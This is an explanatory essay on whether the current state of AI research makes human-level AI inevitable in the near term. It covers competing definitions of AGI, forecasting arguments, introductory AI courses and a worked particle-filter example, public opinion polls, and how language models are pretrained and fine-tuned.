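# Does the current state of AI research make human-level AI inevitable in the near term?

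## What "human-level", "near-term" and "inevitable" mean

Human-level AI is AI that can do at least the cognitive work people can. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s. Many people now take recent results in AI research as proof that it must arrive within a few years, while others conclude from the same results that it is still far away.

People who know the field well disagree just as much. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), the most common label for human-level AI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, did not believe it. In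 Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, concluded that differing definitions account for part of this disagreement. It also found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Agreeing on definitions will therefore not end the dispute, but it helps to show which parts of it are about more than wording.

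Five technical terms come up constantly in the debate. In machine learning, programmers run a procedure, called training, that adjusts a program's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples or score well on some measure, instead of writing out the program's rules themselves. The program is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units, each of which adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. A model, such as GPT-6 Astra, is the network together with its adjusted numbers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models with each other and with people. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a job through a series of actions instead of giving a single answer.

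### Definitions, tried on a doctor

OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Information Age, defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Hassabis uses a psychological standard, human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Sarma and colleagues list several more definitions. One requires AI to match the best human professionals in virtually all cognitive tasks, another requires it to automate nearly all AI research, and some researchers score systems on a battery of cognitive tests. "Transformative AI" is defined only by its effects, as AI that changes the economy or society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

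The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines two terms. It was run by AI Impacts, a group that surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do the work better and more cheaply than people. For the HLMI question, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

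HLMI also has an older definition that is much easier to meet. Sarma and colleagues report that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in a survey published in 2016, used the term for machines that could do most jobs "at least as well as a typical human". The newer definition replaces "most" with "every" and "as well as" with "better", and adds a condition about cost.

A hypothetical AI system questions patients by voice, reads scans and blood results, diagnoses, prescribes and writes referral letters more accurately than most family doctors, and handles the desk work of other professions equally well. It has no hands, so it cannot feel an abdomen or stitch a cut.

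This system may well be AGI under OpenAI's charter, provided that most economically valuable work is of this kind. There is also a good case that it meets Hassabis's standard, since stitching is hardly a test of cognition, although a critic could ask whether it learns from last week's patients as a junior doctor does. It is not HLMI in the AI Impacts sense, because that definition covers every task, and a single physical examination that it cannot perform is enough to disqualify it. Even with skilled robotic hands, it would fall short if each visit cost more than a visit to a human doctor. FAOL is further off still, because it also covers builders, who may have to work on the wet roof of a house unlike the last one.

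Now suppose the hands become cheap and good, comparable machines exist for every other job, and parliament forbids machines to practise medicine. HLMI and FAOL would both have arrived, even though every patient would still see a human doctor, because both are defined by what machines could do.

The survey's definitions of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are nearly equivalent, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Yet the researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues interpret FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a gap, but AI Impacts used the phrase "could be built", which refers only to capability.

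Whether human-level AI is inevitable soon is a question about when the capability first exists, but other forecasts also depend on deployment. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from its spread into ordinary products and from its measurable effects on society. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than wiring, so the lag for AI could be far shorter. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

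### How the meaning of AGI moved

Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, describes how the meaning of "AGI" has shifted. In the 1990s, during one of the slumps in AI research known as AI winters, a small group who still wanted to build thinking machines used the term for their goal. Ben Goertzel, one of them, recalls that people thought you were "a nutcase" for talking about it. The group expected machines to pass the human level eventually and go on to far exceed it, but they called that later stage "superintelligence" rather than AGI.

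Many people have since confused the two. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that people who say AGI nowadays often mean superintelligence, or something like consciousness. Generality and level of ability are independent of each other. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models, which are trained to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate, yet they were general because a user could ask them to do almost anything. If generality is the test, AGI arrived years ago, and Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig said so in 2023. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not need the whole internet to learn what it knows. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative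 spark.

For decades, whenever a program mastered chess, Go or conversation, people in the field redrew the boundary of human-level intelligence to exclude it. Musser writes that the leading laboratories are now trying to remove that boundary. The essay introducing the DeepMind Institute, by Shane Legg, James Manyika and Hassabis, starts from the premise "As we near AGI". OpenAI has made bolder claims about AGI while becoming vaguer about what the term means. Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Spyglass reported, and said it was no longer a contractual trigger, referring to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it an "irrelevant marketing term" and in the same interview suggested that it was "close, at least". Walsh agreed that it is a marketing term and added that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising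 money.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from an association that runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared the September announcements with tests that researchers have proposed. Neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and no generally accepted test exists. Astra's scores vary widely with the test and the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, it scored 62.7% under the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% under one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The organisers warned against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. On AutomationBench, Astra scored 41.4%. A speaker can therefore choose a definition that Astra meets or one that it fails, so an announcement that AGI has arrived is weak evidence about how close HLMI is.

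### Possible, likely soon, inevitable soon

"Near-term" here means within about ten years after a claim is made. For a claim made in December 2026, the limit is the end of 2036, which includes Hassabis's forecast but not the survey's date of 2047.

The claim that human-level AI is possible is the weakest of three that people often conflate. Its best support is the human brain, a physical system that already does what such an AI would do, and anyone who rejects the claim would have to show that brains do something no machine could. Unlike the first claim, the claim that human-level AI is likely soon depends on dates, and therefore on measured rates of progress, the gaps that remain and how accurate past forecasters have been.

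"Inevitable soon" is a much stronger claim. It means that human-level AI will arrive within the period whatever people choose and whatever obstacles appear. Evidence for it would have to show that human-level AI would arrive in that period even if investors withdrew their money or governments tried to halt the work.

Suppose a careful forecaster puts the chance of human-level AI within ten years at 60%. The forecaster believes it is likely in that time but not inevitable, since there is a 40% chance that it won't arrive. The outcome may already be fixed, with the 60% reflecting only ignorance, but in that case nobody can yet tell from the state of research what the outcome is, so the research still doesn't show that human-level AI is inevitable soon.

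Even a very high probability does not make human-level AI inevitable, because the forecast may depend on what people choose to do. A forecaster might say 95% because she expects nobody to make a serious attempt to stop its development. AI Impacts set a similar condition in its survey, telling respondents to the HLMI question to assume that scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption". Their answers therefore cannot show that HLMI would still be developed if such a disruption occurred.

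The word "inevitable" also needs a time limit. In *On Inevitability*, an essay mainly about superintelligence, Borretti (2026) points out that almost anything, including human extinction, will happen over a long enough future. Borretti proposes the term "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Without a stated n, a speaker can defend a claim about the distant future and then use it as if it were about this decade.

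Several people accept one of these claims and reject another. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it forever, and wants to delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It therefore treats superintelligence as inevitable, but not as bound to arrive soon. Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* (2025) gives reasons to expect AGI soon, then sets out a plan for preventing it, which assumes that it is not inevitable. In 2019, Altman told the *New York Times* that "technology happens because it is possible", a remark that the journalist Garrison Lovely discusses in Obsolete's *Human-level AI is not inevitable*. Read literally, the remark implies that any possible technology is inevitable. Critics at the AI Now Institute argue in *The AGI Mythology* that such talk helps make AI's present course look unavoidable.

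### From the state of research to "inevitable soon"

Anyone who argues from the current state of research to "inevitable soon" relies on four premises, usually without stating them:

1. The methods behind present systems are of the right kind to reach human level.
2. Researchers can supply what those systems still lack, and in time.
3. Progress continues at something like its recent pace.
4. Nothing stops the work or delays it for long.

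Agüera y Arcas and Bach are in effect arguing about the methods. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task because predicting text well takes so much knowledge of the world that mastering it makes broader ability possible. Bach's complaint about data is evidence that people learn by some better process. It counts against the premise only if inefficient learning also fails to reach human level, which researchers can test by looking for abilities that do not improve however much training a model gets.

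Long-term memory and learning lasting new skills during use are two abilities that AI may still lack. The test for gaps like these is whether they close after researchers have named and measured them, and how quickly.

The premise about pace concerns money and computing power as much as ideas. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis largely assumes this premise. They say a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could undermine it.

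Regulation and backlash also bear on the last premise, which differs from the others because it is about decisions. Its defenders say that AGI is too useful not to build, and that if one laboratory holds back, another will go ahead. Lovely replies that technology comes from deliberate human choices, and that people have shaped those choices before. Borretti adds that only two companies, both in one city, lead the field, and that they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. That count leaves out Google, but even three such companies would be easier to regulate than a technology anyone could build in a basement.

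Suppose someone is 90% confident of each of the four premises, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. That is enough to call human-level AI likely in the near term, but all four premises would have to be certain to call it inevitable.

The same arithmetic can also make human-level AI look less likely than it is, because any forecast looks improbable when split into enough steps, and these four premises describe only one route. Someone who doubts that present methods are enough has good reason to reject "inevitable soon", but to conclude that human-level AI is far away, they must also argue that no other method will turn up soon.

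## What introductory AI courses teach and what the public expects

Many people first learn how AI methods work in an introductory course. A student who has worked through a method by hand knows how simple each step is, and may conclude that human-level AI must be far away. Most people have never taken such a course and know AI from chatbots, the news, films and advertising. Pollsters have asked them how soon machines will match human beings.

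### The Stanford course of 2011

In autumn 2011 Stanford University offered its introductory AI course free online to anyone. The teachers were Sebastian Thrun, who had worked on Stanford's self-driving cars, and Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google and co-author of a popular textbook. Rob Rambusch, a software project manager in New York who took the course, put the audience at 160,000. Students watched short videos, some only seconds long, and answered quizzes in between. They had 72 hours for each exam and did not have to write any programs.

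The syllabus began with search, then covered probability, machine learning, planning, robotics and language processing. In search, a programmer describes a problem as a set of states, with a start, a goal and the allowed moves between them, and the program tries sequences of moves until one reaches the goal. A route planner works this way, with towns as states and roads as moves. Probability includes Bayes' rule, a formula for updating the probability that a hypothesis is true given new evidence. In machine learning, students learned to fit statistical models to examples. A planning program works out a series of actions that leads to a goal.

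Thrun also taught particle filters, which track something a program cannot observe directly, such as a vehicle's position. They draw on several of the other topics and are simple enough to work through by hand.

### Finding a robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot is somewhere in a corridor ten metres long. Its program has a map with doors at metres 2 and 5 and plain wall everywhere else, but no information about where the robot starts. The robot's sensor reports "door" 80% of the time beside a door and 5% of the time beside plain wall.

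The program starts with ten guesses, called particles, one at each metre. The sensor then reports a door. The program weights each guess by how probable that report would be if the guess were right, so the two guesses at doors get 0.8 each and the other eight get 0.05 each. The weights add up to 2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.05 = 2. Each guess at a door therefore has 0.8 ÷ 2, or 40%, of the total, and each of the others has 2.5%.

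Next the program draws ten new guesses at random, in proportion to those shares. A typical draw puts four guesses at metre 2, four at metre 5 and one each at metres 1 and 4. The robot drives three metres forward, the program moves every guess three metres forward as well, and the sensor reports a door again. The program repeats the weighting:

| Guesses before the move | Position after the move | Weight of each guess | Share of the total |
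|---|---|---|---|
| Four at metre 2 | Metre 5 (door) | 0.8 | 91% |
| Four at metre 5 | Metre 8 (wall) | 0.05 | 6% |
| One each at metres 1 and 4 | Metres 4 and 7 (wall) | 0.05 | 3% |

After two readings, the program assigns a 91% probability to metre 5. An exact calculation with Bayes' rule over all ten starting positions gives 92%, so ten guesses are almost as accurate. For a car that could be anywhere on a road network and pointing in any direction, an exact calculation would be far too slow, but a few thousand guesses take little computation. A working filter also adds a small random error to each move, because wheels slip.

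The method is clever, but people did much of the work before the robot moved. They drew the map, chose doors as the landmarks and measured how often the sensor was wrong. If someone carries the robot up to the next floor, the program will keep calculating positions on the floor below.

### What students concluded

In *AI Class Wrap-up*, a blog post dated 2 January 2012, one student called the course's examples "very far from the early dreams" of intelligent machines. The student admired the teaching, especially Thrun's account of the self-driving cars, but was disappointed that the course hardly touched on general reasoning and problem solving. To the student, most of the methods seemed to be useful mathematics and statistics that "aren't really about intelligence as such". The student granted that a search engine or a self-driving car might be intelligent in some sense, but added that nobody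 could hold a conversation with one about what it was doing.

The post attributed this to the state of the field rather than to the teachers. Researchers had turned to practical problems, partly because a project with an obvious industrial use wins grants more easily than one that might produce results in fifty or a hundred years.

Rambusch, who had never studied AI before, enthusiastically praised the teaching but offered no opinion on human-level AI. Two blog posts can't show what the typical student in an audience of 160,000 thought. Some years later, a cognitive science class reached a firmer conclusion in a student book, *The Singularity Isn't Nigh and Here's Why* (2020). In the summary by Erica Kleinknecht, the instructor, AI was far from human-like and might never get there.

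### McCarthy's list

The blog post also cited John McCarthy, who helped start AI research in the 1950s and had complained that computer science was suffering from a "fit of pseudo-practicality". He made the complaint in a paper on what human-level AI would require. An earlier version from the late 1990s, *From Here to Human-Level AI*, sets out the requirements in detail.

The central distinction is between a "bounded informatic situation" and the "common sense informatic situation". In a bounded situation, like that of the robot in the corridor, a person decides in advance which facts the program must take into account. People spend their lives in the common sense situation, where nobody has fixed in advance what might matter.

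McCarthy illustrates this with a physics exam that asks how to use a barometer to find the height of a building. The examiner expects students to compare the air pressure at the top and bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer off the roof and time its fall, compare the length of its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height. Anyone marking these answers needs some physics and a lot of ordinary knowledge about roofs, shadows and janitors, and no programmer could list all of it beforehand.

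To cope with situations like this, a system would need:

- common-sense knowledge of the world, especially of what actions and other events lead to;
- languages that can express whatever a person or robot is able to find out about the world;
- "elaboration tolerance", the ability to take in a new fact about a problem without starting again from nothing;
- nonmonotonic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions that further information may overturn, as when someone assumes that a bird can fly and then learns that it is a penguin;
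- the ability to reason about the context of a statement, and to step outside that context;
- introspection, for example to judge how well it is using its own thinking time;
- a uniform way of reasoning about actions, including conditions that nobody mentions. Air passengers have to wear clothes, but no travel agent reminds them.

McCarthy thought the widest gap was in heuristics, the rules of thumb people use to decide where to look first. In 1959 he proposed a program that would accept such advice from people, but almost forty years later neither he nor anyone else had made a start on the problem.

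These requirements specify what a system must be able to do, without specifying how. McCarthy doubted that a human-level program would contain a separate part for each of them. In a set of slides, he applied further requirements of this sort to both neural networks and logic-based programs. One is the ability to judge what would have happened if another car had come over the hill while you were overtaking. He wrote that neural networks "should work eventually", but that the approach that starts from the problems the world presents was ahead at the time.

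That order has since reversed. Today's leading models are neural networks, and chatbots can discuss the barometer or the oncoming car in ordinary English although nobody gave them a logic for doing so. They may not meet every item on the list, but a student who expected logicians to work through it one formalism at a time would have predicted much slower progress than there was.

In *From here to human-level AI*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that new ideas were "almost certainly needed", so nobody could reliably predict when human-level AI would come. He thought it might take five years or five hundred, but was inclined to bet on this century.

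### What courses teach now

Two American professional bodies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, publish guidelines for computer science degrees about once a decade, and universities around the world use them. For the latest edition, known as CS2023, they brought in the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Two members of the group that drafted the AI part, Eaton and Epstein, in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*, compare its minimum classroom hours with those of 2013:

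| Topic | 2013: about 80% of students | 2023: all students | 2023: extra for those studying AI in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental issues | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Search | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Machine learning | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Applications and societal impact | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 16 | 18 |

The 2023 edition recommends teaching neural networks and generative models, which produce text or images, while the 2013 edition recommended neither. Much of the old syllabus remains. Every computer science student is supposed to spend more hours on search than on machine learning, probability is still included, and planning and robotics remain as electives.

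In October 2023, Eaton, Epstein and their colleagues sent a nearly finished version to AI researchers for comment. Some replied that it gave too little attention to the classical techniques, while others said it looked archaic.

The guidelines' draft AI chapter, ACM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), addresses hype fairly directly, describing "artificial intelligence" as "both a technical term and a marketing keyword". It recommends teaching the Turing test and its flaws, how careless evaluation can exaggerate a system's performance, and the shortcomings of chatbots and image generators.

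Individual courses differ a lot. Michael Wollowski of the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology in Indiana believes that CS2023 still treats neural networks as secondary. His paper *Towards an AI Course Based on Neural Networks* (2025) describes a ten-week course that covers very little search and no probability. Students build neural networks from scratch and train them to recognise handwritten digits. Later they read the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and adapt a small language model to a collection of children's stories.

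Students also write a Sudoku program that tries numbers and backs up whenever it gets stuck, then an essay on whether the program is intelligent. Some weeks later, they train a neural network to solve the same kind of puzzle from examples, without giving it a solving procedure. Comparing the two shows them how little of the second solution anyone wrote by hand. Wollowski also has students guess the next word in passages from literature and technical writing and compares their guesses with ChatGPT's. He tells them that calling language models mere next-word predictors understates what the models can do.

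Margaret Fleck's course at the University of Illinois keeps more of the older material and is more sceptical in tone. In the opening lecture for autumn 2025, *Introduction*, Fleck says the course will cover popular current techniques and historical ones "that may still be relevant". She tells students that AI results "have consistently been overly hyped" and gives the example of Tesla's claims about fully autonomous driving. She links the hype to cycles of boom and bust, in which optimism attracts funding and disappointment then drives it away. The lecture's illustrations include a car stuck in wet concrete, a ChatGPT crochet pattern for a banana that produced two yellow balls, and robots falling over at a 2025 competition.

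In the same lecture, Fleck said that the field "may be hitting the limits" of what brute force could achieve, because there was no obvious way to find much more training data. Models kept improving over the following year, but that alone doesn't show whether brute force was responsible.

A student at Rose-Hulman and one at Illinois could easily form opposite impressions of how far AI has to go, even though both learned accurate things about the same technology.

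### What the public expects

The shortest timelines come from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults in the week ending 5 October 2025. After reading brief descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, 49% of respondents said that expert-level AI would exist within two years, or by autumn 2027, and 49% said that superhuman AI would exist within five. By contrast, the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047.

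The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, describes the 49% in its survey as "the majority of those surveyed", though 49% is slightly less than a majority. The answers also depend on the survey's wording. A respondent who took "expert-level" to mean expert at some things could reasonably have said that such AI was almost here.

YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult US citizens between 31 March and 2 April, using a volunteer panel weighted to match the population. It asked how likely it was that AI "will eventually become more intelligent than people". Ten percent said it already was, 20% said very likely and 24% somewhat likely. Another 27% said not very likely or not likely at all, and 19% were unsure. Because "eventually" sets no date, the answers do not show when respondents expect this to happen.

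Two other questions in the same poll are more useful, because one of them looks exactly ten years ahead, which is also the limit of "near-term" here. YouGov listed 22 kinds of work and asked how AI compared with people who do them professionally, now and a decade from now. Each respondent saw 15 of the 22, so about 750 people answered for each kind of work. The table gives the share who thought AI equal to or better than professionals:

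| Kind of work | Now | In a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% |
| Creating software | 54% | 55% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 49% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 42% |
| Performing surgery | 27% | 34% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 22% | 25% |

The two columns are very close. The largest rise among the 22 kinds of work is only 12 points, for driving, and the three-point fall for translation is too small to mean anything. Most respondents expected AI to equal professionals in ten years' time at only five of the 22.

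Someone who expects human-level AI within a decade should expect AI to be at least as good as people at all of these. But only 25% expected this for complex ethical decisions, and 19% were unsure. Unless respondents left ethical judgement out of their idea of human-level ability, probably no more than about a quarter of the public firmly expects human-level AI by 2036. That is hard to reconcile with the 49% who told the Future of Life Institute that expert-level AI would be here by 2027. The polls had different samples and were six months apart, but the likelier explanation is that people think of an impressive chatbot when asked about "expert-level AI" and of a surgeon or a judge when given a list of jobs.

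An older result supports this. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a report on a survey of Americans, doubted that differences between survey forecasts came from the different definitions respondents had read, partly because a July 2017 pilot with another definition had produced similar results. If people give much the same dates for differently defined machines, they are probably answering from a general impression of AI rather than from the definition they were given.

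Forecasts of specific quantities avoid part of this problem. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe, puts the same questions to experts and to a sample of the general public. On most of them the public expected slower progress than the experts did:

- By 2030, the median member of the public expected AI to score 50% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might occupy a doctoral student in mathematics for several days. The median expert expected 75%.
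- The public expected generative AI to assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, and the experts 18%.
- The public gave a 22% chance that AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium" such as the printing press, and the experts 32%.

To check whether members of the public had answered carelessly, Murphy and colleagues compared people who had forecast well in other studies with people who had forecast badly. Neither group systematically expected faster progress than the other. Experts expected faster progress than the public, but the gap was modest. When an expert and a member of the public were paired at random, the expert was only 16% more likely to be the one expecting faster progress.

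None of these LEAP questions is about when human-level AI will arrive, so the answers do not directly contradict the 49%. But the answers make it hard to believe that half the public has thought through what expert-level AI by 2027 would involve. Someone who really expected it would presumably also expect AI to help with far more than a tenth of working hours in 2030.

In a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll, a slight majority of adults said AI was developing faster than they had expected. This suggests that many of them had once expected too little, but people who have been surprised may overcorrect, and the poll is no reason to trust their new expectations more than their old ones.

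People who ask a chatbot whether human-level AI is near may get a more optimistic answer than other people would give them. Researchers gave the same survey of attitudes toward AGI to seven language models and three samples of people. The models scored between 3.32 and 4.12 out of 5, with GPT-4 the most positive, while the people averaged 2.97. The survey measured how favourable the answers were, not how soon anyone expected AGI, and later models may well score differently. A model's favourable answers are not evidence about when AGI will arrive, because the model learned to write about AGI from what people had written.

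### From the syllabus to a date

People who work on the latest models may underrate the argument that human-level AI is far off because the methods taught in introductory courses are narrow. The argument starts from knowledge of how programs work, which most people lack. Fleck's lecture mentions both HAL 9000, the talking computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and a robot that cleans swimming pools within a few paragraphs, and a student who knows how the pool robot works will not mistake it for an early HAL. Advertisers call many products intelligent, but anyone who has worked through an example like moving ten guesses along a corridor can ask what a product computes and which parts of the problem its designers solved in advance.

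As a description of the systems of January 2012, the blogger's verdict was also correct. None of them came near human-level AI.

To conclude that human-level AI is far off because the methods they learned are narrow, students have to assume that their course covered the methods that will matter and that whatever is missing will take a long time to find.

Courses can offer little support for the first assumption, because they teach methods that have already been shown to work. In autumn 2012, less than a year after the Stanford course ended, three researchers at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep neural network, meaning one with many layers. Their result turned much of the field towards the methods behind today's systems. Eaton and Epstein note that the 2013 curriculum guidelines still did not recommend teaching neural networks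 at all. Those guidelines remained the current edition for ten years.

Much the same thing happened to the next edition, CS2023. Large language models came into wide use in the 18 months between its first draft and final version, and the committee had to add them. Eaton and Epstein expect more such surprises and ask teachers to keep the material current themselves. A committee probably could not do better, because its guidelines must last a decade and suit both small colleges and large universities.

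Teachers also find it hard to forecast AI progress. The slides for *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021–22 course at the University of British Columbia, predicted that widely used AI would consist of tailored solutions, "not general intelligence". They listed "semantically rich language understanding" among the technologies that would take off more slowly, along with childcare and eldercare. A few slides earlier, they showed a comic poem about Elon Musk in the style of Dr. Seuss, which the language model GPT-3 had written on request. The poem was evidence that language technology might take off sooner, but it was easy to dismiss as a curiosity. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and language quickly became people's main use of AI.

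Even a fully up-to-date syllabus would not allow students to work out when human-level AI will arrive, because they cannot predict from a method's description how well it will work with more computing power. Fleck tells students that some of today's popular approaches date from the 1940s but did not work until computers were fast enough. A student who learned about neural networks in 1990 might have understood the mathematics perfectly and still been unable to predict what a network a million times larger would do.

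McCarthy refused to make the second assumption, that the missing pieces will take a long time to find. He agreed with the disappointed student that something important was missing, and he had spent decades working out what it was, but his estimate ranged from five to five hundred years. Norvig's view is just as much of a problem for the argument. He taught the 2011 course and knew its methods as well as anyone, and by 2023 he was saying that AGI had already arrived.

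The blogger wrote in 2012 that human-level AI was "a long way" from the systems of the day, but gave no date and ended by urging readers to hold out for intelligent machines. Ten years later, people were talking with programs about what those programs were doing, one of the abilities the blogger had found missing. However, a chatbot's fluent answer may not accurately describe how it works.

Nor is any of this evidence that human-level AI is close. A student who has just watched a neural network learn to solve Sudoku on its own might conclude that it is, because the methods seem general. This also assumes that the course covered everything that matters, and that whatever remains can be added quickly. A syllabus that lags behind research may leave out recent dead ends as easily as recent breakthroughs.

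This evidence does not show how much courses change what students expect, because none of these teachers or students measured it. The feedback Wollowski collected is about the assignments, the readings and the amount of technical detail. To find out, a teacher would have to ask students when they expect human-level AI, or how likely they think it is within ten years, before the first class and again after the last. The teacher would also have to ask similar students taking another subject the same questions at the same times, because a major AI announcement during the term could change everyone's answers.

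## How present systems are trained, and what the method does and does not show

A student can track the robot in the corridor by hand because there are only ten guesses to move. Nobody can do the same with a frontier model, one of the most capable models of the day, because it contains billions of adjustable numbers. Each step in making one is still simple enough to describe, and people draw opposite conclusions from that simplicity. Some think a program trained to predict text can never come near human level, while others think the method has worked so well at every size that a large enough version must reach it.

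### From raw text to an agent

Training starts with a very large body of text and computer code, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network's weights, also called parameters, are numbers that start out random, so its first predictions are worthless. At each position in a passage, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the training program looks up the probability given to the token that actually comes next.

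The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. A model that was certain of the right token would have a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Take the text "Snow is cold", and suppose that each word is one token:

| Right token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| is | 0.25 | 1.39 |
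| cold | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Average | | 2.53 |

The average is the model's loss on the text, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Perplexity is *e* raised to that average. Here it is about 12.6, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 12.6 equally likely tokens.

The program then improves the weights by gradient descent. For each weight, it calculates how much the loss would change if the weight rose slightly, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss rises by 0.3 for each unit added to a weight, and the step size is 0.1, the program lowers that weight by 0.03. If many such changes raise the probability of "cold" to 0.40, the loss on that token falls to 0.92 and the average loss to 2.30. The program repeats this process over trillions of tokens, without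 anyone programming in facts about snow.

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) shows that predicting the next token is the same task as compressing data. A token that the model gave a probability of one quarter takes two bits to store, and one that it gave a probability of one half takes one bit, so better predictions make smaller files. A model can lower its loss on a passage by memorising it, but it can lower its loss on new passages only by learning regularities that they share with the old ones.

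This first stage, pretraining, produces a model that continues whatever text it is given. The model may well respond to a question with more questions, as though it were continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers.

Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or software that must pass a set of tests. The model might attempt a problem eight times and get it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. In a common version of the method, the training program makes the tokens in the two right attempts more probable, in proportion to the 0.75 by which they beat the average, and the tokens in the six wrong attempts slightly less probable. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and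 the model learns nothing from them. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore depends on pretraining to produce a model that sometimes succeeds.

Users can also improve a model's results without changing its weights by using more computing power when they run it. A "reasoning" model writes out its working at length before it answers, and each line can build on the one before. A developer can also run the model many times on the same problem. If it solves the problem one time in five, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of including at least one correct solution, though a checker must be able to recognise it. In practice, attempts at the same problem tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain is usually smaller.

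Ordinary software, often called a harness, turns the model into an agent. It gives the model a goal and a list of tools. When the model writes a request to open a file or run a test, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the job is finished, or until the time or money runs out.

According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply that knowledge. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, likewise describes the later methods as mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. Both accounts may understate what reinforcement learning contributes, because a model that practises on many checkable problems can come to rely on methods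 that are rare in its pretraining text.

### The scaling law of 2022

Developers can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they must decide beforehand how large to make it and how much text to use. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many smaller models, that helps them choose.

The influential 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, implied that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make its model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

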